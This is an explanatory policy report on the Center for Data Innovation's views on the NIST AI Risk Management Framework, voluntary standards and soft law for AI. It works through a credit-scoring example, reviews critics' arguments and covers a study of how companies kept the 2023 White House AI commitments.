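# The Center for Data Innovation on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and voluntary AI standards

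## The Center for Data Innovation, NIST and the AI Risk Management Framework

The Center for Data Innovation (the Center) is a think tank in Washington that studies public policy on data and technologies that depend on it, including artificial intelligence (AI). It is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a larger research institute for science and technology policy. The Center argues that governments should manage the risks of AI mainly through technical standards, voluntary frameworks and industry commitments, and should be wary of broad new regulation.

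Much of that position depends on the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide that any organisation can use to find and handle the risks of an AI system.

Lawyers would call the AI RMF soft law, meaning rules without direct legal force, such as codes of conduct, guidelines and company commitments. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that a court or agency can enforce. The distinction is not absolute, because a customer can write a voluntary framework into a contract, and a legislature can cite one in a statute, as some US states have done with the AI RMF.

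### The Center, its people and its money

According to the Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center*, staff in Washington, London and Brussels develop and promote policies to get the most out of data-driven innovation in business and government. The Center's premise is that data can bring very large social and economic benefits if public policy allows it. Castro applies the same premise to AI. In February 2023, Castro's *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* complained that lawmakers talk a great deal about responsible AI but few have considered what responsible regulation would be.

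Daniel Castro, the person most closely associated with the Center's views on AI, joined its parent, ITIF, in 2007 and founded the Center. On 4 May 2026 he became president of ITIF, succeeding Robert Atkinson, who had founded the institute in 2006 (ITIF, 2026). The announcement indicated that Castro no longer directed the Center, but his biography on the Center's site still listed him as director in December 2026.

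The other main author on this subject is Hodan Omaar, who was a senior policy manager for AI. Before joining the Center, she worked as a technology and risk management consultant in London and as a crypto-economist in Berlin. The Center for Data Innovation's *Hodan Omaar* now lists her as a former staff member. She left after 25 November 2025, when the Center for Data Innovation (2025) was still publicising her comments on a White House science programme.

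The Center's money comes through ITIF. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists about sixty donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Five are foundations and one is anonymous. Most of the others are companies and trade associations, including several firms that build leading AI models or the chips for them: Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. ITIF does not publish the amounts, so readers cannot tell how large each company's contribution is or how much of the total reaches the Center. These companies have an interest in how strictly governments regulate AI, which is a reason to check the Center's factual claims carefully but does not determine whether its arguments are sound.

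### Why NIST writes guidance

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, and its traditional work is measurement. Its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), takes its title from the federal government's new name for the technology. The menu above the page lists services including calibration, laboratory accreditation, official time and reference materials. Reference materials are samples whose properties NIST has already measured, and laboratories buy them to check the accuracy of their own instruments.

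An agency like NIST cannot license AI products or fine the companies that sell them. Its influence depends on companies finding its work useful, or on others with legal power using it.

Private bodies write most technical standards in the United States. A technical standard is an agreed specification or method of measurement that people can use to build or test a system. NIST contributes expertise and sometimes a first text. In a current pilot project, NIST collects views on a topic, turns them into a preliminary draft, takes further comments and then plans to submit the result to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The first of these drafts, on how developers should document AI systems for the public, was open for comment until 16 September 2026.

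In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress also directed NIST to produce the AI RMF as a voluntary framework.

### From request to framework

NIST began in the summer of 2021 with a request for information, which asked the public what the framework should contain. It published a concept paper that December and a first full draft in March 2022. NIST released the second draft on 18 August 2022, and MeriTalk (2022), a government technology news outlet, reported that it built on comments on the first draft and discussions at NIST's second workshop. In a note to reviewers, preserved in the comments of the consultancy Avanade (2022), NIST set a deadline of 29 September for comments, announced a third workshop for 18 and 19 October and promised a finished version in January 2023.

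NIST kept to that date and released version 1.0 on 26 January. The work had taken 18 months and, by NIST's count, drawn about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations.

The document has two parts. Part 1 covers how an organisation should frame AI risk, who the framework is for and what makes a system trustworthy. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a trustworthy system works correctly and reliably, is safe, and withstands attacks and faults. People can see how it works, understand its results and hold somebody responsible for them. It also protects privacy and limits harmful bias. Part 2, the "Core", divides the practical work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into subcategories. Saxton (2026) counts 72 subcategories in the practitioner's cross-reference *NIST AI RMF 1.0*.

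NIST fixed the character of the thing before it wrote any of this. NIST's *Appendix D* gives ten attributes that guided the work from the start, and four of them matter especially here:

- The framework is voluntary (the same item also has it "pro-innovation").
- It is non-prescriptive. NIST offers a catalogue of outcomes and approaches, and leaves each organisation to choose among them.
- It is "law- and regulation-agnostic", so that a company can use it under whatever legal regime applies, at home or abroad.
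- It is a living document, which NIST should update readily as the technology and people's understanding of it change.

These choices limit how specific the framework can be. NIST wanted the same text to serve a hospital, a car maker and a start-up with ten employees, and a text that general cannot contain many numbers. It does not give engineers the error rate at which a system becomes unacceptable.

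### A credit-scoring model under the four functions

Suppose a lender wants to use a machine-learning model to decide on personal loans. The model estimates an applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and repayment history. The lender approves anyone below 8% and turns down the rest. NIST gave loan applications as one example of where AI risks reach ordinary people.

Govern comes first and covers the whole organisation and every stage of a system's life. The lender decides who is responsible for the model, who may switch it off, and how often to review it. The first item under this function, in Saxton's paraphrase, is to understand, manage and document the legal and regulatory requirements for AI. For a lender, these include the federal rules against discrimination in credit.

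Mapping means establishing the context of one system and working out what could go wrong there. The lender writes down what the model is for, whom it affects and where its data came from. The training data will normally cover only people who received loans, since nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. If loan officers ten years ago were too hard on some group of applicants, the data contain few examples to show it. The data may also come from years of low interest rates. A team that has mapped the system properly knows both facts before it looks at any accuracy scores.

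Under the Measure function, the lender analyses those risks, using numbers where it can and judgement otherwise, and tracks them over time. It compares predicted defaults with real ones. If the model gave a batch of borrowers a 4% risk and 7% of them defaulted, its estimates are too optimistic and many people near the cut-off should not have had the loan. The lender also compares approval and error rates between groups of applicants and checks whether staff can explain a given refusal. It repeats the tests every few months, because a fixed model can become less accurate as the economy changes.

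In the Manage function, the lender acts on the results. It might retrain the model, move the cut-off, send borderline cases to a loan officer, or withdraw the system. The lender records the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it. It also needs a way to take complaints, which may well reveal a problem that the first round of mapping missed.

NIST does not tell the lender what answer to reach at any stage. If two approval rates differ by five percentage points, the framework gives the lender good reasons to notice the gap and investigate it, but sets no threshold above which the lender must stop using the model. NIST also does not check the lender's work, so a lender that does all of this badly, or skips it, will not hear from the agency.

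The same model is also subject to binding law. Federal credit law requires a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision. If the lender is a national bank, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises it. The OCC (2026) set out its own framework for bank examiners to evaluate AI, including its use in credit decisions. The framework's headings (risk classification, human controls, testing, performance monitoring) overlap a good deal with NIST's, but the OCC also sends examiners to inspect the bank.

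### The framework in late 2026

Version 1.0 is still the only complete version. In July 2024, NIST supplemented it with a profile for generative AI, which applies the framework to that field. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* records that a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure, followed in April 2026. An OECD (2026) register of national AI policies lists the framework as non-binding and voluntary in an entry from May 2026.

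The main text of the AI RMF is now under revision. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies, over 25 of which name NIST directly (NIST, 2026). One was to revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026, NIST still described the revised version as in progress. On 30 September 2026, NIST changed its topic page to call AI "super intelligence" but kept the framework's old name. Saxton's cross-reference, which he last checked on 10 November, uses version 1.0.

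It is hard to say how much the revision will change the framework. Deleting a few words would leave the four functions as they are. But the 2023 summary lists the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm, and expects responsible AI to be equitable, so a zealous editor could cut much more. If NIST cut back the guidance on bias, the lender in the example would lose some useful advice, but the statute against discrimination in credit would apply as before.

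### What part the Center played

The Center's visible role in the making of the AI RMF was limited to 29 March 2022, when Omaar moderated the opening panel, on the framing of AI risk and the framework's audience, at NIST's second workshop. According to NIST's agenda (2022), the panel was to discuss how to provide a "structured, yet flexible approach" to risk for the enterprise and for society. Her four panellists were Tara Hairston of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI), Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin and Christian Troncoso of BSA, a software trade association.

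The subject was central, since Part 1 of the finished document opens with framing and audience, and the second draft drew on the workshop. But Omaar's role as moderator was to ask questions, and the agenda lists no position for Omaar or the Center, so there is little basis for crediting either with any particular passage.

Neither the Center nor ITIF is among the 106 numbered entries from 2021 in NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. Both are also absent from NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) and *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*. The "ITI" that does appear is the Information Technology Industry Council, a separate trade body. The Center and ITIF are also not on the list of those who commented on NIST's generative AI profile in 2024.

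There is no sign that the Center filed a formal comment on either draft. It could still have contributed in ways these lists do not cover, since NIST also invited comments on the December 2021 concept paper and held many small meetings. The technology industry was still represented, as Amazon Web Services, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Visa all commented on the second draft in their own names. All five, or their parent companies, are among ITIF's current donors.

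When NIST released the finished framework on 26 January 2023, it published statements from some of the organisations that had committed to use or promote it. It is unclear whether the Center was one of them, or whether it welcomed the framework that day.

In May 2019 the Center wrote to NIST about technical standards for AI and their relation to oversight. It sent the letter more than a year before Congress ordered the AI RMF and nearly three years before there was a draft to comment on, though readers could easily take it for a comment on the framework. The letter is good evidence of what the Center wanted from NIST, but not of its opinion of the framework.

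## The argument that technical standards should come before oversight

On 10 May 2019, the Center for Data Innovation (2019) sent NIST a letter in response to a request for information about AI standards. Castro signed it with Joshua New, then a senior policy analyst at the Center. They complained that people used "AI standards" to mean both technical standards and the oversight of AI, meaning the rules and supervision that hold those who build or use it to account. They argued that policymakers focused far too much on oversight, and that oversight could not work well until the technical standards existed.

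### Measures before rules

Castro and New reasoned that nobody can enforce a rule on AI without a way to tell whether a system complies. Their example is judicial decision-making, where the law may require transparency. Suppose a court wants software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. One company publishes its full source code, which hardly any judge or defendant can read. Another keeps its code secret but lists the five facts that most raised or lowered each score. Both can call their product transparent. Until someone defines transparency and decides how to measure it, the court cannot objectively check whether either product meets the legal duty, or which does so better. Castro and New thought this uncertainty also discouraged courts from using such tools. They thought makers of self-driving cars would likewise rely on standards for accuracy and reliability, and public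 agencies buying AI would rely on standards for security and accessibility.

Castro and New next claimed that policymakers were neglecting this work. They gave no figures, and the federal government had already started on it. Omaar (2022) recounts in *U.S. AI Policy Report Card* that the Trump administration ordered NIST in February 2019 to plan the government's part in developing AI standards. Congress was not rushing into oversight either. Omaar counts 130 AI bills that members proposed in 2021, of which three passed. Castro and New may well have been right about where policymakers' attention went, but there was little new federal oversight for the standards to catch up with.

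They then argued that rushing to write rules without the necessary technical understanding "will ensure that these rules are arbitrary and ineffective". This is much stronger than their earlier remark that standards are "often" a prerequisite for oversight. The weaker claim is a reason for NIST to get on with writing standards, but oversight as a whole should wait only if standards are always a prerequisite.

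The court example supports the weaker version, because the legal duty already exists and creates the need for the standard. Some duties can be enforced without a standard. The lender in the credit-scoring example must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, and an examiner can check whether the refusal contains any. Congress did not need an agreed measure of explainability to impose that duty. But a limit on how often a self-driving car may fail to detect a pedestrian means little until people agree on the test.

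Castro and New called oversight important but asked NIST to put technical standards first, so that later rules could reduce risk without holding back useful products.

### China and the wireless standard

The letter's second reason for NIST to hurry was that other countries were also writing standards. Castro and New accused China of a history of undermining international standards with national ones that work as trade barriers. In 2003 China required all wireless devices to support WAPI, a standard for encrypting wireless traffic so that outsiders cannot read it. WAPI was incompatible with the encryption standards other countries used, so a foreign laptop maker would have had to add it or stay out of the Chinese market.

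They wrote that by 2019 China had turned to gaining influence inside international standards bodies, and might use that influence to shape AI standards in ways that disadvantage foreign firms. They wanted the US government to keep a strong presence in those bodies and promote standards that give no country an unfair advantage.

WAPI is good evidence that a government will use a standard to protect its own market, but weaker evidence for the danger Castro and New had in mind, because China imposed WAPI at home and did not have to persuade an international committee. They also did not say what became of the mandate. The rivalry has little bearing on when oversight should begin, since a government can send engineers to standards meetings and pass laws in the same year.

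### From the report card to the Action Plan

By July 2022 international competition had become the Center's main theme on standards. Omaar graded nine areas of US policy on a four-step scale and gave technical standards the second-highest grade, "meeting expectations", meaning that policy was keeping the country level with its competitors. She praised the American system, in which private bodies write voluntary standards as needs arise. One of her examples was the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose definitions of vehicle autonomy help car makers comply with Department of Transportation rules. However, she found government engagement abroad lacking.

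Omaar had three recommendations:

- NIST and the Commerce Department should work with the US Trade Representative on an AI standards strategy for the Indo-Pacific.
- NIST should help set up an AI standards hub like the one Britain was piloting, to help organisations take part in writing standards.
- American negotiators should use the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for talks between the two governments, to resist separate European standards.

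The last of these came from the EU's draft AI Act, which would have let the EU write its own technical specifications where it found existing standards missing or inadequate. Omaar cited the WAPI case again but was slightly less pessimistic about China than the 2019 letter. China had set a target of matching 85% of its domestic standards to international ones. She read this as a move towards harmonisation, but noted the worry that China might instead bias the international process.

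She also repeated the example of transparency in court almost word for word, but did not use it to argue that oversight should wait. She gave the AI RMF one neutral sentence, saying that NIST was developing a voluntary framework. Omaar had moderated NIST's panel on the framework four months earlier.

When the White House invited ideas for its AI Action Plan, the Center's submission of 14 March 2025 urged the administration to keep NIST's AI Safety Institute but change its work (Omaar, 2025). The institute had mostly set technical benchmarks and helped to test models before release. Omaar wanted it to focus on evaluating models after deployment, arguing that the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. She contrasted this approach with SB 1047, a Californian bill that, as she described it, would have required developers to predict a model's harms before training began.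 The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

She also asked for two national databases. An incident database would record cases where AI had gone wrong in use. It could include a case Omaar described elsewhere in the submission, in which an insurer used an AI model to decide how long to pay for a 91-year-old Wisconsin man's care after a fall, and allegedly stopped paying too soon. A vulnerability database would list weaknesses in AI models, including ones that had not yet hurt anybody, so that people using those models could protect themselves. Security specialists already have a national database like this for ordinary software.

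She also asked for free, open-source tools for testing and securing AI. She pointed to SELinux, security software that the National Security Agency helped create and that people now use around the world.

All this would supply some of the evidence that Castro and New had complained was missing in 2019. But Omaar modelled the incident database on the Food and Drug Administration's for medical devices and the National Transportation Safety Board's for aviation. Both depend on binding law, which requires device makers to report deaths and serious injuries and aircraft operators to report accidents. Omaar did not say whether AI companies would have to report anything. If reporting were voluntary, the database would probably fill up with the failures of the more honest companies, so some oversight would have to come before the measurement.

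### The successor to the AI Safety Institute

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the department describing CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

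In 2026 members of Congress proposed two bills that deal with CAISI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from Senators Young and Cantwell, has a title on voluntary standards and testing, with a subtitle on CAISI. The Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) includes an endorsement from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, which argued that the United States must empower NIST and CAISI if it is to remain a leader in AI.

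The Center's response to the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act departs from the 2019 letter, because the draft contains binding oversight. Cybersecurity Dive reported that large developers would have to publish risk assessments and that CAISI would certify the private organisations that audit them. Maldonado (2026), in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, gave the Center's view that this basic design moves in the right direction. Under the draft, a body inside NIST would develop measures while also helping to run the oversight. Castro and New gave no test for deciding whether this is too early for oversight.

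CAISI's actual position in 2026 was weaker. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as expert but short of money, authority and influence. The administration had put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and had delayed, then approved, OpenAI's GPT 5.6, with CAISI playing only a marginal role in the decisions. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on the most advanced models. If the reports are right, the government was controlling the release of models while withholding test results that outsiders could have used to judge its decisions. That would be close to the arbitrary oversight the Center warned of in 2019.

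### When would the standards be good enough?

Castro and New did not say when oversight could begin. They did not specify a minimum set of standards or who would decide when that set was complete.

A government that had strictly followed the 2019 letter would still have been waiting five years later for many of the measures it needed. A joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017. According to Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, most of the committee's work so far concerns management, basic concepts and terminology. According to a 2024 NIST plan quoted in Lane (2026), *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, few of the committee's projects dealt with measurement, and none with measuring the effects of deployed systems on society. The AI RMF, which sets no thresholds, does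 not fill this gap.

Hurrying the standards has its own risk. Mueller and Yoo, two legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania who favour private standards, cite the competition between computer network standards in the late 1980s and early 1990s. ISO planned its standards in advance, with the support of many governments, and produced a design too complicated to be practical. The Internet Engineering Task Force approved standards only after seeing working versions, and its protocols won. Mueller and Yoo conclude that a premature AI standard could give an illusion of safety. So if standards have to wait for engineers to learn what works, and oversight has to wait for standards, the public could go without protection for a long time.

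The EU passed its AI Act first and left European standards bodies to write the technical details later. This gives everyone a reason to finish the standards, but companies may face duties before they know how to meet them. Mueller and Yoo think such uncertainty hurts small firms most, since they cannot afford their own specialists.

Technical work also cannot settle every question. Suppose the lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people. It makes no errors in either group, but the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. To approve 70 from each group, the lender would have to refuse ten people who would repay and accept ten who would default. An engineer can measure both the errors and the gap exactly, but a legislature still has to decide which of them the law should limit.

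A system can also score well on a poor measure. The ACLU (2022), a civil liberties organisation, gave NIST the example of a medical system that uses the past cost of treatment to decide which patients are sickest. If hospitals have spent less on Black patients, the system will underestimate their needs even if it predicts cost accurately.

Mueller and Yoo accept that standards for bias contain value judgements, and they propose bringing campaigners and academics into the standards bodies along with industry. They admit that this is hard, because large companies employ people to work only on standards and charities seldom can. They also show how a body could outvote the public's representatives and still claim consensus. If those representatives hold 15% of the places and object, the agreement of the other 85% may be enough. To prevent this, they suggest requiring agreement within each group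 separately.

If oversight cannot begin until the standards are ready, the companies it would cover have some influence over when it starts.

### Would companies follow a voluntary framework?

Even a finished standard has no effect if companies ignore it, and EPIC's *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022) made this complaint about the second draft of the AI RMF. EPIC, a research and campaign group in Washington, liked much of the draft, especially its advice to carry out impact assessments and regular tests for accuracy and bias. It thought regulators could use such specific advice to guide enforcement, which is similar to what the Center wanted standards to do. But EPIC argued that without outside review or penalties, companies had little reason to spend money on the framework and could falsely claim to follow it.

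EPIC asked NIST to write penalties into the document, which could not have worked because NIST has no power to punish anyone. EPIC also asked, more realistically, for guidance that regulators could use to build their own enforcement.

The ACLU argued that a company that has invested in a tool wants to sell it, and called it "unrealistic" to expect a voluntary framework to make the company give it up. It wanted a regulator or a binding agreement with a third party. Yet its own comments include two examples of companies abandoning products without an order. Amazon scrapped a hiring program that was biased against women, and Microsoft withdrew image-analysis features that guessed people's emotions and gender. The Amazon program was also inefficient, though, so dropping it cost the company less than giving up a profitable tool would have.

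Mueller and Yoo concede the central point. Some standards pay for themselves, because they let products work together. A standard for reducing discrimination may only add costs, at least at first. They argue that private standards are still the best of the imperfect options, and that several outside pressures make companies take them seriously:

- The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes deceptive claims. This answers EPIC's worry about false claims of compliance, but does nothing about a company that makes no claim.
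- Discrimination and negligence law already apply to AI, and a court may treat compliance with an accepted standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care.
- Companies may adopt demanding standards to avoid something stricter from the government.

All of these depend on binding law or the prospect of it. A promise to hold back oversight until standards are ready would weaken the threat of law that Mueller and Yoo's defence relies on, so their defence is a better argument for developing standards and oversight together.

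An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues more broadly that AI risk management, on its present path, will suit the routines and technical staff of large companies but will not reduce harm enough. According to the essay, this is because each company works on its own component, usually the model, when much of the harm comes from how people and institutions use it.

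The essay compares this with Hurricane Katrina. After the levees failed, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But weak public services and other decaying infrastructure, which better levees do not fix, had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

Most of this criticism is not aimed at the AI RMF. The Knight institute credits the framework for considering organisations and affected people as well as the technology, but faults later work by NIST and CAISI for narrowing to tests of models. Omaar made a similar complaint in 2025 when she called for evaluation after deployment. They differ on who should do the work. The Knight institute wants outside experts to help decide which risks to tackle and how, while Omaar mainly wanted better data and tools for government and industry. The essay's charge is also a forecast, supported by reasoning and cases rather than a count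 of harms.

### No measured effect so far

It is unclear whether the AI RMF has changed what companies do or reduced the harm their systems cause. EPIC and the ACLU wrote before NIST finished the framework. Mueller and Yoo wrote afterwards, as did the Knight institute, but neither reports a measured effect.

Lane, an emerita professor at New York University who wrote her report under an agreement with NIST, writes that, more broadly, there is no formal or shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust. Her report is about the documents that standards organisations issue, but the same difficulty applies to the AI RMF. She proposes writing down in advance what a standard should change, measuring it before and after, and comparing the people the standard affects with a similar group it does not affect.

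Suppose that 50 lenders adopt the AI RMF and their wrongful refusals fall by a tenth. These lenders may already have been more careful than others, or their regulators may have become stricter that year. To tell whether the framework caused the fall, an evaluator would need to compare them with similar lenders that had not adopted it, and check what each lender had done to adopt it. NIST lets every organisation choose which parts to use, so one lender may have rebuilt its testing while another only wrote a policy document.

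## The argument that voluntary commitments adapt faster than law

The Center also argues that governments should try voluntary rules, or soft law, before passing new statutes, because companies can write and revise rules for AI faster than legislators can. This argument would hold even if every technical standard were ready.

Soft law covers several different things, and they differ in who checks them and what happens to a company that falls short.

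| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | An industry body or a government | Sometimes an outside body, sometimes only the public | A complaint, expulsion or a public explanation |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often together with a government | Usually nobody, unless the text names someone | Bad publicity, and possibly a case for deceiving the public |
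| Voluntary framework | Often a public agency, such as NIST | The organisation that uses it | Nothing |

A lender can ignore the AI RMF without breaking a promise, because it never agreed to follow the framework. A company that signs a commitment at the White House does make a public promise, but someone still has to check whether the company kept it.

### Castro's case and its source

Castro made the argument in one paragraph of his February 2023 report, just before his ten principles for regulation. He advised policymakers to always explore alternatives to regulation, and wrote that rules an industry sets for itself might work as well as rules imposed from above, or better. He called soft law "often superior" because the private sector can typically create, implement and update rules faster than legislators and regulators can. He thought this mattered especially for AI, where new threats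 appear quickly.

The claim about speed is plausible. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it was still a proposal when Castro wrote nearly two years later. But he treated how fast companies can write a rule as evidence of how well it works, and didn't address whether they would follow it.

The only source Castro cited for the effectiveness of self-regulation was his own 2011 ITIF paper, *Benefits and Limitations of Industry Self-Regulation for Online Behavioral Advertising*. He held that self-regulation was essential to protecting privacy in behavioural advertising, which tracks what people do on the web to choose the adverts they see. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Industry Leaders Discuss Benefits of Self-Regulation for OBA* quotes his reasoning that industry experts review what companies do, turn the best practices into guidelines, and keep changing the guidelines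 as industry leaders respond. His 2023 paragraph on soft law doesn't mention any limitations of self-regulation, although the 2011 paper's title refers to them.

Elsewhere in the 2023 report, Castro complained that medical licensing boards and state bars, which consist of working professionals, can keep out AI services that perform as well as their members do. He did not present this as a limitation of soft law, and an AI trade group would lack the boards' legal powers. But established AI companies that write their own industry's rules would have a similar reason to hinder newcomers.

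ITIF launched the 2011 paper at Microsoft's policy centre in Washington, and its announcement listed nuclear power among the industries where self-regulation is the preferred norm. American nuclear plants also need a federal licence, and the regulator can shut them down, so nuclear power better illustrates self-regulation working alongside law than replacing it.

### How self-regulation fared in online advertising

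The advertising industry had tried self-regulation before Castro wrote his paper. The World Privacy Forum (2011), a research group that campaigns for privacy, described the results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Network Advertising Initiative, a self-regulatory body for online advertising companies, originated in 1999, when the FTC was interested in how advertisers tracked people. By 2003 that interest had faded. The initiative shrank to two members and let its audits and rule updates lapse.

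The advertisers could update their rules as often as they liked, but they had little reason to once the FTC stopped scrutinizing them. This counts against the argument that voluntary commitments adapt faster than law.

In its history of privacy self-regulation, the World Privacy Forum found that most programmes had failed in at least one substantive way and many had disappeared. The group has firm views on the subject, and its test for failure is broad, since a programme could fail in one way and still do some good.

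*Why Industry Self-Regulation Can Work*, an opinion article in the trade publication Digiday, gave the industry's side and defended a newer advertising code as a good-faith effort that was working. The Council of Better Business Bureaus, an outside body, enforced that code. The code is the more promising precedent for Castro's argument, but the AI commitments he later praised had nobody to check on the companies.

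A witness who had written about self-regulation since 1997 told the Senate Commerce Committee that it works best when the government credibly threatens to step in. The advertising initiative's decline after 2003 fits that view.

### The White House commitments and the dispute over auditors

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden administration on eight commitments. These included having people attack their models to find weaknesses before release, and protecting the models' weights, the learned numbers a thief could use to run a copy.

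Castro and Omaar called this heartening in a statement from the Center for Data Innovation. They argued that governments and companies can create and refine such commitments much faster than laws, and that working with industry experts would allow "responsible oversight" without hindering innovation. They urged the administration to encourage its allies, especially the EU, to follow its lead and avoid heavy-handed rules such as the AI Act.

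The argument soon gained some support when the White House closed a gap in its voluntary commitments within two months, which few legislatures could have done. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could have signed it and taken on very few obligations. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

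Castro and Omaar recommended the commitments to Europe as a substitute for law, but the White House (2023) presented them as steps companies could take at once while it moved "urgently on regulatory action". The companies likewise said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Omaar had described a fuller model of soft law the year before in the Center for Data Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence Export Competitiveness RFC* (2022), which was submitted as comments to the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that promotes American exports. She reported that researchers had counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI by May 2021, and contrasted the EU's plans with lighter approaches in Asia. Singapore's voluntary framework advised organisations to match their precautions to the size and nature of the risk. Japan's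 economy ministry preferred to set goals and work with businesses on non-binding guidelines. In 2021 it judged binding requirements across all AI systems unnecessary "at the moment".

The Japanese ministry considered audits compatible with voluntary guidelines. It wanted businesses to choose a form of assurance that suited the risk, from checking their own work to an external audit. Under this approach, a shop might check its own product recommendations, while the lender in the credit-scoring example would probably bring in an outside auditor.

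Omaar did treat them as rivals in March 2024, after the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, had called for independent audits of AI systems. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she replied that policies should lead businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers". She argued that policymakers should rely on voluntary frameworks because these are more adaptable, dynamic and effective.

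The concern about cost is fair, especially for a small company where one auditor's fee might pay for an engineer. The claim about effectiveness needed evidence, and Omaar gave none in the statement. Hiring an independent auditor would be one of the better ways to get that evidence. If the lender publicly claimed to follow the AI RMF, an auditor could check whether it had compared predicted defaults with actual ones.

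The Center's 2019 letter treated technical standards as groundwork for oversight, which implies that audits should follow once there is a good way to measure what the auditor is checking. By 2024 the Center's position had moved a long way. Omaar was telling policymakers to rely on voluntary frameworks, and her reasons would apply just as well after the standards were finished, so someone who accepted them might never want the government to require audits.

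The Center did not consistently hold the second position. In June 2026, Maldonado gave qualified support to the draft Great American AI Act, which provides for outside audits of large developers.

### A voluntary code the Center opposed

In December 2025 the Japanese government's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters issued a draft code on generative AI and intellectual property. Developers would outline how they built and trained their models, describe where the training data came from and keep records of the process. They would also publish a yearly statement on compliance and notify the Cabinet Office, which would list their responses in a public registry.

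The Center published Cory's criticism of the draft, *Japan's Draft AI IP Code Misses the Mark, Undermining US Alignment*, in April 2026. Cory thought it technically impossible to comply with one principle, which would have developers determine whether the training data contained anything "identical or similar" to a particular output. He argued that a large model learns statistical patterns from all of its data, and that developers do not keep records detailed enough to trace an output back to its sources. He also objected that the draft set no clear limit on how long companies must keep records, and that detailed disclosure could expose trade secrets.

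Cory wrote of "requirements" and "a compliance obligation", but the draft was soft law. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, said it fell under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 and created no new statutory obligations. According to Adnkronos' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* (2026), companies could either comply or explain publicly why they would not. Publicity was therefore the main pressure on them to comply.

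The draft also qualified several of its demands with the words "to the extent technically possible and reasonable". Cory predicted that companies would use this wording as an excuse, leaving a registry full of explanations instead of disclosures. He may be right that companies would decline to do what this voluntary code asked, but they could do the same with codes the Center likes.

The Center's support for soft law therefore depends on what the rule contains. Cory did not object to voluntary governance in general and praised Japan's earlier record of it, but he disliked a code that called for specific disclosures.

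Japan revised its draft code, and BSA, the software trade association, welcomed an amended version that took its recommendations into account. The government adopted the legally non-binding code on 25 August 2026, about eight months after the first draft, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). The minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, did not rule out further measures.

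### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all 16 companies that eventually signed, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company brings in outsiders to attack its models or limits access to model weights to staff who need it. Two researchers separately made each of the resulting 480 judgements. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest.

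The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 25 out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24. Apple met four, though it had signed only in July 2024 and had about five months to comply. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

The average slightly overstates the companies' performance. They scored 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them, but the researchers gave full marks to the half of the 16 companies that made no models that produce either. Without those 32 points, the companies met exactly half of the remaining indicators (224 of 448).

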